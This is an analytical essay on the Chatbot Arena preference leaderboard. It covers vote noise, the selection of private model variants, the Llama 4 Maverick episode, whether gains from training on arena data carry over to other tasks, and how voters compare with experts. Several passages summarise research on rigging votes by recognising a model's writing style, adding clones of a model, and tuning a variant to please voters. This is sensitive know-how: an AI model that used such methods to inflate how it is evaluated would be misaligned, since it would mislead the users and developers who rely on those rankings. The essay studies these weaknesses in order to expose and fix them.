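The meaning of 52% also depends on how Surge counted ties. If reviewers and voters both had to name a winner, chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, so 52% would mean the votes were worthless. That is hard to reconcile with Frick and colleagues' evidence that votes have some connection with correctness. If ties counted as a third option, and reviewers used the three options about as often as voters do in the 140K dataset, chance alone would produce about 66% disagreement, and 52% would mean the votes were noisy but still carried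 information. Surge also sells the alternative to crowd votes, which is a reason to want the missing details, though not to dismiss its argument.

Arena's organisers correct for some of the biases that Surge complains of, such as the preference for longer answers. Surge considers this futile and says that "you can't patch a broken foundation". Statisticians can adjust for length because it is easy to measure, but they can't adjust for false answers if voters don't notice the errors, because the votes then contain no record of them.

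Landgrebe and Smith gave a less hostile description of the votes in October 2026, when they concluded that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries", and not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. Their paper's main thesis is that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but this conclusion doesn't depend on it. The conclusion is less well supported than it appears, because they rely on the audit by Singh and colleagues, which did not study why voters prefer one answer to another. Arena's founders might still accept much of the description, since persuading users is one way to satisfy them, although persuading and satisfying users become different things when users can't check the answer.

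### Rigged votes and fragile rankings

Some voters may be dishonest as well as careless. Battles hide the models' names, but each model has recognisable writing habits. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer. In a simulation, they estimated that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the order near the top if Arena had no defences. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced the number to hundreds. The Bradley–Terry model links all the scores, so a vote on a battle between two models can also raise the score of a third.

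*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed that even sincere votes can distort a ranking. Someone who wants to promote a model can ask questions only in a language it handles unusually well and then vote honestly. In a public dataset of about 100,000 votes, this could lift a model by up to 15 places. A developer could also enter extra models that beat rival models but lose to the one it wants to promote. The researchers trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points for each rival ranked below them. Political scientists have long known that voters and parties can game the Borda count, and the Bradley–Terry model in effect produces the same ordering.

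Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers, who already used bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and checks for suspicious users, and were adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. The developers said in the same paper that they knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. These defences make an attack harder, but they cannot stop someone who hires enough real people. Leaderboards with more votes are also harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. In their dataset, moving a model up two or three places took under 2% of the votes. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, the same share would be up to 100,000. The newer leaderboards for code and search are much smaller, so they are easier to manipulate.

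Rankings can be fragile even when everyone votes in good faith. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched several datasets for the smallest set of results they could remove to change which model ranked first.

| Dataset | Results removed | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
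| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two models that changed places in the Chatbot Arena result were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Both of the removed votes recorded surprising losses to models ranked below 40th. Basketball rankings are nearly as fragile, and careless voting can't be the cause there. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, Arena's 2023 set of comparisons by experts, is sturdier because of its annotators and its carefully written questions. It also contains only six models, which leaves less room for near-ties. Replacing people with AI judges did not make rankings consistently sturdier.

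This fragility matters more for evaluation than for training. Two votes can decide first place when the leading models are nearly tied, but they would barely change a reward model trained on 57,000 votes. Organised manipulation could harm both uses. If enough people vote for one model's answers because they recognise its style, a reward model trained on those votes will learn to reward that style.

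### The facts in dispute

Supporters of training can accept the algebra but deny that it describes Arena. They can argue that developers win votes mainly by raising Q, and point out that most of the best model's gain in the experiment by Frick and colleagues remained after adjusting for style. If they are right, models trained on arena data should also improve at tasks that no arena voter judges. Gains that disappear outside arena-style prompts would mean that developers have mostly been raising S.

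The two camps of critics disagree about how well the votes reflected quality in the first place. That depends on how often casual voters choose a false answer over a true one, and on whether experts would do much better with the same pair. If the error rate is low, the votes remain useful for evaluation even if nobody should train on them, but if it is as high as Surge believes, they have little value for evaluation either.

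Both camps' cases rest on more than wasted effort. In the algebra, style is harmless padding, but a model could also win votes by flattering users or sounding certain when it is guessing. If training on votes makes models less honest or less calibrated, a developer might have reason to stop even when users like the results. If someone could estimate S well enough to subtract it from V, the measurement-only camp would lose its main objection to training on what remained.

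## Choosing a model variant by its vote score

A developer who tests many versions of a model on Arena and releases the highest-scoring one lets votes shape the model without training on them. This is best-of-n selection again, applied to whole models instead of single answers.

A version can score highest because it was lucky in its battles or because voters really prefer it. Luck inflates the published score only until new votes bring it down. If voters really prefer the version, its advantage lasts, and the public gets a model with whatever traits earned that preference. Much of the argument between Singh and colleagues and Arena's organisers comes from failing to separate these two effects.

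### The lucky winner

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each copy's score has a 95% margin of 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who publishes the highest score can therefore expect it to be about 20 points too high, without having improved the model.

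In general, the expected inflation is

inflation = c(N) · σ

where σ is the standard error of one score and c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Singh and colleagues calculate that a model which meets evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes. (This fits Arena's published margins well. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 5,125 votes, the formula gives a margin of 9.5 points, and Arena reported 9.) Putting the two together gives the following inflation, in points:

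| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The inflation in the top score depends more on the number of votes than on the number of variants. Testing 50 copies of a model instead of 10 increases the inflation by less than half, and collecting four times as many votes halves it.

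The two sides of the dispute nearly agree on how much choosing the best-scoring variant inflates its score. LMArena puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the same case, but their approximation runs somewhat high for numbers this small, and the exact calculation gives 14. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the bias "tiny". That is fair for most of the leaderboard, but in September 2026, 13 points separated first place from eighth.

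How quickly the inflation fades depends on whether Arena keeps the test votes. If it pools n test votes with m fresh ones, the inflation shrinks to n/(n + m) of its original size, so it halves once there are as many fresh votes as test votes. If Arena discards the test votes and starts again on release, the inflation disappears at once. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, and conclude that developers can't gain from noise in private testing as long as the public score uses only fresh votes.

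### The version voters prefer

Real variants differ from one another. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores, meaning the scores they would have after an unlimited number of votes. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the winner's expected lead over the average variant is c(N) times that. The lead splits in proportion to the two variances:

lasting part = c(N) · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

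inflation = c(N) · σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

A larger τ makes the winner's lead bigger and the inflation smaller, because luck decides fewer of the contests.

The experiment by Frick and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large τ might be. They trained nine copies of one small model, changing only the reward model, and the copies' Arena scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. Noise alone would have produced about 8. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 16. A developer who tried out different personalities could easily get a wider spread.

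Singh and colleagues assumed a much wider spread. In their best-known simulation, they drew the variants' true scores from a normal distribution centred on 1200 and found that the best of 10 stood about 100 points above the average. An appendix to the same preprint gives a lift of 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures can't come from the same distribution, since the first requires a τ of about 65 and the second about 27.

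The table shows what each spread would mean for a developer who tests 27 variants with a standard error of 10 points:

| True spread τ | Winner's published lead | Lasting part | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (identical copies) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 16 (from Frick and colleagues) | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| 27 (simulation, 20 variants) | 58 | 51 | 7 |
| 65 (simulation, 10 variants) | 131 | 128 | 3 |

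*Feedback on Figure 7* correctly objects that the 100 points follow entirely from a variance the researchers picked. The simulation also contained no voting noise, so all 100 points were real differences by assumption. The Decoder nevertheless reported them as the outcome of controlled experiments with near-identical variants, although nobody has measured a 100-point gain of that kind.

A developer can still gain a good deal under the smaller estimate. With a τ of 16, testing 27 variants adds 27 lasting points. A developer whose typical variant is 25 points weaker than a rival's could therefore finish ahead if the rival tested only one. Singh and colleagues show the same reversal in another simulation.

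Arena's organisers see no harm in the lasting part of the gain, and *Feedback on Figure 7* says that helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job". That would settle the matter if vote scores measured only quality, but selection also rewards style. Variants of one model may well differ more in style than in quality, since they usually share most of their training and so most of their knowledge. If the standard deviation of style among the variants is twice that of quality, and the two are independent, only about 5 of the 27 points would come from quality and the other 22 from style. Willison suspects something similar, noting that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on Arena.

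### What the audit found

Arena does not publish a list of the unreleased models it tests, so Singh and colleagues searched for them. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site and ask the models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the scores. The researchers used the answers to match the models' codenames to companies. They acknowledge that some matches may be wrong, and they could not match 14 of the models.

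*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. OpenAI had three, including one found only on the separate leaderboard for images, where Meta had another 16. Companies may have been testing several variants privately before the audit. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day with a newer version. The researchers doubt that a company could do this without having several candidates in testing. This evidence is circumstantial, because companies also time their announcements to answer each other.

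The audit recorded which variants were on the site, but not their scores or why Meta made them. Some may have been serious candidates for release and others quick experiments. A few of the recorded answers suggest that the variants' styles differed a lot. When asked for its name and maker, the variant called kronus replied "Llama, trained by Meta." Another, called spider, opened with "A refreshingly direct question!", promised no fluff, and went on to explain the acronym, the training data and the thousands of GPU hours. If voters consistently preferred one of these styles, testing both would have revealed it.

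Researchers at Cohere entered their own variants to see what multiple entries could achieve. They first submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that handles images, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them.

Singh and colleagues present this as a conservative estimate of the advantage. LMArena replied that they had left out the margins of error, which were 27 points for the first score and about 20 for the second, so the ranges overlap widely. With those margins, two identical copies should differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The gap is noise, as LMArena says, but a developer who could publish the higher score would still benefit from it, as Singh and colleagues say. With two copies, the expected gain is about half the gap.

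The second test used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well enough internally to be final candidates. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If their margins were similar to those of the smaller model, their ranges also overlap, but only by about 9 points. The difference was still probably real, because under the same assumption, equal models would end up 38 points apart less than 3% of the time. However, a single pair is little evidence of how far apart variants usually are.

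### Clones in public view

Hays and colleagues studied a related tactic that needs no secrecy, in which a developer puts several near-identical models on the leaderboard. Each extra copy is another chance to get a high score by luck. They treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, simulated votes in the same quantities as Arena's real ones, and added between one and five clones of each model in turn. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. Gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes, such as those for coding and expert prompts. They went mostly to models with many close rivals, where a difference of a few points can change a model's rank by several places.

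They propose that Arena should make each developer rank its own models in advance. If a model outscored any that its developer had ranked above it, Arena would cut its score to the lowest score among those models. Cohere's two identical copies scored 1069 and 1052. Under this rule, Cohere's best score would have been 1069 if it had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, and 1052 if it had ranked the other first. Cohere had no way of knowing which copy would score higher, so on average its best score would have been 1060.5, the same as it could expect from entering one copy.

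Hays and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their scheme. A developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one might rank the open-weight model first, so that a poor result for the closed model would not hurt the open-weight model's chance of leading among open models. The scheme also does not change voters' real preferences. Hays and colleagues suggest that developers use private testing to learn how their own models compare, which would show them the version voters like best.

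### Arena's rules before and after the audit

Singh and colleagues called the private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since 1 March 2024. The text from that date partly supports both sides. LMSYS invited open-source and commercial developers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels. It said that a model would stay until its rating stabilised "or until the model provider withdraws it", and that developers would receive the result privately. Readers could therefore tell that a developer could test a model in secret and then withdraw it. But in its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

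On fairness, LMArena said that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's systems had room for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Letting every developer submit variants on the same terms still favours a company that can afford to produce 27 variants of a model.

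LMArena also changed how it labels scores. It had been listing models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Under the new rule, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the score "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants, with 2,000 votes each, inflates the score by about 16 points. If LMArena pools the votes from before and after release, about 8 points of inflation remain when the mark is removed. A developer with exactly 10 variants would not have received the mark and could have expected 12 points of inflation when the model was listed.

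The current rules are broader. Arena (2026) marks a score as preliminary whenever it is based on votes cast before the model's release, and keeps the mark until enough new votes have come in. Developers also cannot pause or stop testing of a public model once it has begun. These rules deal with luck reasonably well, but they don't reduce the lasting gain from choosing the version voters like best.

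### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena leaderboard. People who tried Maverick were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The released model was different from the one ranked on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes as "optimized for conversationality".

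In the statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, Arena's organisers said that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what they expected from developers. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. They also promised to update their policies to prevent further confusion. According to The Decoder, the downloadable version did significantly worse, and Meta later acknowledged using a chatbot optimised for the benchmark.

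By mid-2025, LMArena required each listed model to be version-controlled and to stay unchanged while listed. Under the current rules, a newly launched model must also be publicly available through its API for at least 30 days, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard. A developer can therefore no longer win votes with one model while offering customers only another, but it can still tune the model it offers to appeal to voters.

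The experimental Maverick had held second place even though it was not the model Meta released. That is hard to reconcile with one of Arena's replies to the audit a few weeks later. The organisers said on X that their policy stopped developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The policy may always have had that aim, but Meta got round it in this case.

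The Maverick case is the best public evidence that a developer can create a large, real gap in votes between two versions of the same model. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, because Meta has acknowledged optimising one version for this purpose. The case also shows why even the part of a score that would persist with new votes can mislead. Unlimited new votes would have confirmed that voters liked the experimental version, but users would have learned nothing from them about the version they could download.

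The published battles show which answers won, but not whether the gap between the experimental and released versions came from training. Meta might instead have made several dozen versions for other reasons and entered the most popular. Only Meta's training records could settle the question. The votes also do not establish that the tuning made the model worse at anything. The experimental version may have been just as good at mathematics or coding as the released one, but chattier.

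### Measuring the gain

Arena already has most of the data needed to measure the inflation. For every model tested before release, it could publish the number of variants, the winner's score from the test votes, and a second score calculated only from votes cast after release. The average drop from the first score to the second is the inflation. It should be about 13 points for 27 near-identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and less if the variants really differed.

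Singh and colleagues ask for the scores of rejected variants to be published. This would also reveal τ, and therefore how many lasting points a developer gains by testing more versions. To find out how many of those points reflect quality, outsiders would have to run the winner and some of the rejected variants on tasks that no arena voter judges, then compare the winner's lead there with its lead in votes. Only the developers can provide the rejected variants, and a company that has just announced a high score has little reason to do so.

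## Do gains from arena data carry over to other tasks?

In 2025, Singh and colleagues tested whether training on arena data makes models better in general. They trained three small models on different amounts of arena data, then tested them on prompts from Arena and on an unrelated exam. Models trained on more arena data did much better on the prompts but no better on the exam. The researchers concluded that the gains were "highly specific" to Arena, but the exam they chose could not have provided much evidence either way.

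### Three models, two tests

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from the family behind Cohere's Command models, each on a different mix of two data pools. One pool held samples from Arena battles, and the other was a proprietary collection covering instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Arena samples made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three mixes. Each model trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128 examples each.

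The arena test used the 500 English prompts of ArenaHard. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better ones. The exam was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
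| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract reports "relative performance gains of up to 112%". The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, and that rise of 26.4 percentage points is 112% of the starting value. The same rise from 45% would have been a relative gain of 59%, so the 112% figure is high in large part because the first model was weak.

On Arena's scale, a win rate of 23.5% puts a model about 205 points behind its opponent, and 49.9% puts it almost level. If GPT-4o's choices match those of voters, the arena data raised the model's rating by about 204 points, about 154 of which came from the first 30% of the data. The best copy in the experiment by Frick and colleagues gained only 38 points, but their copies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Cohere's best mix only matched. Improving a finished model like Llama is harder than bringing a rough one up to its level.

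With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the overall rise. But the researchers trained each mix only once, and a second run might have scored somewhat differently. They consider their estimate conservative because they did no tuning and because some companies may have 5 to 10 times as much arena data. That is reasonable for the gain on Arena, but it doesn't help settle whether the gains carry over, since more data could also produce larger gains on other tasks.

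### What MMLU can detect

Singh and colleagues define overfitting as strong performance on familiar material and worse performance on unfamiliar material. By that definition, the MMLU scores are weak evidence of overfitting. The model with the most arena data scored only 0.6 points below the one with none, and the model in the middle scored lowest, so the losses did not grow with the amount of arena data. The appendix's description of the three models' scores as "very similar" fits these results better than the main text's statement that performance "slightly declined".

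Almost no fine-tuning data would have improved the MMLU score of Cohere's model, because a language model learns most of its facts before post-training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets and tested each copy on 11 benchmarks. MMLU accuracy stayed between 54.7% and 55.7% whichever dataset they used, while scores for instruction following ranged from 43 to 53 and scores for safety from 58 to 93. So the MMLU score would probably have stayed flat even if arena data had taught Cohere's model to write better letters, explain things more clearly and follow awkward instructions.

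The fixed training budget also makes the results harder to interpret. Each arena example replaced one from the other pool, so the 70% mix contained less than a third as much multilingual, mathematical and coding material as the 0% mix. If the researchers had tested those skills and found a decline, either the arena data or the missing examples could have caused it. The ArenaHard gain is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may have learned what Arena's visitors like, or it may have needed more examples of people talking to a chatbot, which any popular service could have supplied. If the arena examples included the original answers, many of which came from stronger models, some of the gain may also have come from imitating those models.

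The experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning, without training a reward model on the votes or running direct preference optimisation. Its results therefore apply to developers who train on arena conversations, and only indirectly to those who train on voters' choices.

### Arena's reply

LMArena answered that the 112% claim "is not supported by evidence" for Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human labels. That is correct, since no visitor voted on the three models. But ArenaHard's rankings closely match the voters', so a model that more than doubled its win rate there would probably also gain on the live site. The size of that gain is less certain, because the match could be weaker among models trained on arena data.

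On access to data, LMArena disputed the audit's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions, since the audit counts open-weight models separately from open-source ones, and its two categories add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

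None of this addresses whether the gains carry over, and the reply includes no results from other tasks. Nothing in the reply contradicts the claim that training on arena data helps a model on Arena. In their NeurIPS slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the claim that more data "enables overfitting to the Arena" and supported it with the same ArenaHard results.

### Why last month's prompts help with next month's

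Many of the prompts that arena visitors submit are duplicates. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025 by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Fewer prompts recur from one month to the next. Singh and colleagues report that 9% did from December to January, counting near-duplicates.

LMArena reported more repeats, about 25% of each day's prompts, partly because it used a much looser threshold for a match. Both teams turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely two lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Cohere's researchers required more than 0.95, and LMArena required 0.7, which it chose by reading examples and judging whether two prompts were the same request. The teams used different software to produce the numbers, so the thresholds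 aren't strictly comparable, but the results don't really conflict.

Most of the repeated prompts are of little use to a developer. LMArena reports that 2.1% of prompts were some version of "hi", and it removes duplicates of these before calculating rankings. Many other repeats came from one person asking several pairs of models the same question in a row. Excluding those same-day repeats raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Visitors also ask questions meant to make models fail, and these become more common whenever a new model appears. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" in the 140K dataset. That is about 0.15% of the battles, so a model gains almost nothing from memorizing the answer.

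Memorising prompts cannot explain much of the ArenaHard result either. If 9% of ArenaHard's prompts had near-duplicates in the training data and the model won on all of them, that would account for at most 7 of the 26 percentage points by which its win rate rose. Most of the gain must have come from something the model could apply to new prompts, such as better reasoning, a more suitable length or a tone that GPT-4o rates highly.

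Cohere's 9% is a low estimate of the repeats that the largest companies could recognise, because a company that receives more of Arena's traffic will find more of them. If visitors ask a question twice in December and a company sees a share f of all prompts, the company's chance of having seen that question at least once is 1 − (1 − f)². This is about 12% for a company that sees 6% of prompts and 36% for one that sees 20%.

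Developers can also see from recent prompts how the site is changing. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The share in Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. Whether following such shifts counts as overfitting depends on who uses the model. People who write in Russian benefit from a model with better Russian on Arena or elsewhere, but a company that improves its model's Russian because many Arena prompts are in Russian may be neglecting a language that more of its customers speak.

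### Who asks, and what they ask

Gains are most likely to carry over to people whose requests resemble those on Arena. Programmers are likely to benefit because many of the prompts concern software. Jung and colleagues sorted the 140K dataset by topic and found that model rankings change from one topic to another, so even within Arena, a model's overall score is an unreliable guide to its performance on a particular kind of task.

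Arena data is less useful to people who work with long documents. At the time of the 2025 audit, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words, so a visitor could paste in a short article but not a long contract or a large program. The topics are also uneven. Singh and colleagues note that in the first public release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer.

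Arena's conversations also differ from ordinary use, in which one model usually writes every reply. According to LMArena's (2025) notes on its 140K dataset, visitors to the redesigned site can continue after a vote, but two new models take over, continuing from the winning answer. About 70% of the votes in the dataset were the first in their conversation. When LMArena added the later votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. An advantage on opening questions may therefore not carry over to the second round, even on the same site.

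The voters are a selected group too. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which pools the 100K and 140K releases, points out that the data reflect people's decisions both to use Arena and to vote. Reweighting the prompts can correct for the excess of programming questions, but it can't supply the preferences of people who never used Arena or who read two answers and left without voting.

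### Training on the votes, testing elsewhere

The experiments by Ivison and colleagues address the question more directly than Cohere's, although they are older. Two of their 14 datasets contained Arena votes, one with 20,465 comparisons released in 2023 and the other with 34,269 released in 2024. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train Tülu 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the votes themselves.

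| Test category | Before training | After 2023 votes | After 2024 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.7 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 37.7 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 67.3 | 58.1 |

Both sets of votes improved instruction following by more than 6 points. None of the other human-annotated datasets raised it by more than about 1 point, and only synthetic data from one collection, UltraFeedback, did better than the votes. Reasoning improved by about 2.5 points. These benchmarks do not use arena prompts, so some of what voters teach a model does carry over. (AI judges decide two of the three instruction-following tests, so part of that gain may be style.)

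Training on the votes also lowered the average across all categories, including truthfulness, from 56.8 to 54.7 with the 2023 votes and to 51.5 with the 2024 votes. Safety accounts for the whole decline, and without it the averages would have risen by about 2.3 and 0.4 points. Coding fell by more than 7 points with the 2024 votes, which is odd given how many of the site's users are programmers. This loss may have more to do with the 2024 release than with voting, since two datasets scraped from web forums caused similar losses and the 2023 votes caused none.

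Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven datasets for traits that predict people's choices. The strongest preference they found on Arena was a related one, against answers that refused the request. After adjustment for length, these had a win rate 31 percentage points lower than answers that didn't refuse. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose by 37% without lowering overall performance. The safety loss therefore seems to come from one identifiable preference, which a developer could remove while keeping the rest of what models learn from the votes.

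The training method also matters. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on the 2023 votes and used it for reinforcement learning, the safety score fell only to 79.4, rather than 67.3, and the instruction-following score still rose to 49.7.

In a newer experiment that used arena prompts but not votes, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026, *R-Align*) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on prompts from a public Arena release. They did two runs that differed only in the reward model. The two reward models predicted human preferences almost equally well on the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, with accuracies of 65.2% and 65.1%, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the trained model's combined score for science and mathematics, coding, instruction following and general tasks kept improving in one run and collapsed in the other.

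The researchers think the difference comes from the reasons behind the reward models' choices. Both reward models wrote an explanation before choosing. The one that caused the collapse often picked the right answer for a poor reason, such as its bullet points when its real merit was sympathy. On those preference comparisons, this happened in 62.4% of its correct choices, against 36.9% for the other reward model. One pair of reward models is weak evidence for a cause, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them. But the two runs used the same Arena prompts, and one produced a better model while the other produced a much worse one, so the prompts alone cannot have determined whether the gains carried over.

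NVIDIA has used the votes to train a production model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a commercially usable subset of the 140K dataset, another preference dataset called HelpSteer3, and synthetic safety data. The reward model's accuracy on two outside tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, rose steadily during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the data. In both projects, NVIDIA adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus to good answers that were short, evidently to avoid passing on all of the reward model's biases. Using the votes was compatible with better results on other tests, but neither paper reports results without them.

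### An experiment that would settle it

None of this work includes a control group of people who do not use Arena, ask their own questions and judge the answers blind. Benchmarks can measure coding and reasoning, but the argument for using votes depends on tasks like writing emails and giving advice, which have no answer key.

A researcher could train the same base model in four ways, using the same number of examples for each. The first version would use no arena data. The second would use arena conversations without the votes, and the third would use the same conversations with the votes as a reward. The fourth would use conversations and preferences from a different service, to test whether any human conversations would have the same effect as arena data. Each version would need several training runs, because a single run's result could be due to chance.

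Two groups would then compare the versions. One would be Arena's visitors, with prompts written after the training data ended. The other would be people recruited elsewhere, such as office workers, students and nurses, who would bring their own tasks, long documents included, and would have to give a verdict every time. If G is the gain in points that a version achieves over the one with no arena data, the share that carries over is

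T = G(other people) / G(Arena visitors)

A T of 1 would mean that everyone benefits equally, and a T of 0 that only Arena's visitors do. A negative T would mean that other people are worse off than before, which is overfitting in the strict sense that Singh and colleagues use. T should be reported separately for each kind of task, because it could be high for programming but low for medical questions.

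The number of votes required is manageable. When two models are close, 5,000 votes between them give a margin of about 10 points either way. If arena data produced a gain of 38 points among Arena's visitors, the same as the best copy's gain in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, that many votes would easily distinguish a T of 0 from a T of 1, and probably a T of 0 from a T of one half. Arena could provide the first group of voters within days. Cohere already has two of the four kinds of training data, and it has business customers who could help form the second group.

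## Do casual voters agree with experts and with the facts?

People recruited outside Arena could show whether others share its voters' preferences, but not whether those preferences are sound, since both groups might prefer an answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Researchers have therefore compared votes with experts' choices and, where a question has a definite answer, with the correct answer.

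A voter who disagrees with an expert may be mistaken or may want something else from the answer. When a voter prefers a false answer to a true one, they have more likely missed an error. As with Surge AI's audit, disagreement with experts is also hard to interpret without knowing how often experts disagree with each other.

The usual measure is agreement, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines as the probability that two randomly chosen people, one from each group, make the same choice on a randomly chosen question.

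### One battle, two judges

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to act as experts and judge battles that voters had already decided. They judged 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and apparently as many between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts did not know which model had written which answer. They had to check the facts with tools such as a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

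| Judges compared | Llama-2-13B battles | Chance level | GPT-3.5 Turbo battles | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The experts agreed with each other more often than voters agreed with them. Chiang and colleagues attributed this gap of 5 to 10 points mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They found that the experts disagreed with each other mainly on prompts with no true answer. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo battles, however, voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did.

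These figures look less impressive when compared with the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each judge chose GPT-4-Turbo. Voters preferred it to Llama in 81.2% of battles, and expert 1 did in 89.4%. Ignoring ties, if their choices had been independent, they would have agreed in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of battles. They actually agreed slightly less often. On average, voters' agreement with the experts was only about 6 percentage points above chance, and the experts' agreement with each other was about 7 points above chance.

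Voters deserve some credit for recognising the much stronger model without knowing its name. But the check provides little evidence about whether they can spot the individual battles in which that model gave the worse answer. This matters for training, which uses one battle at a time.

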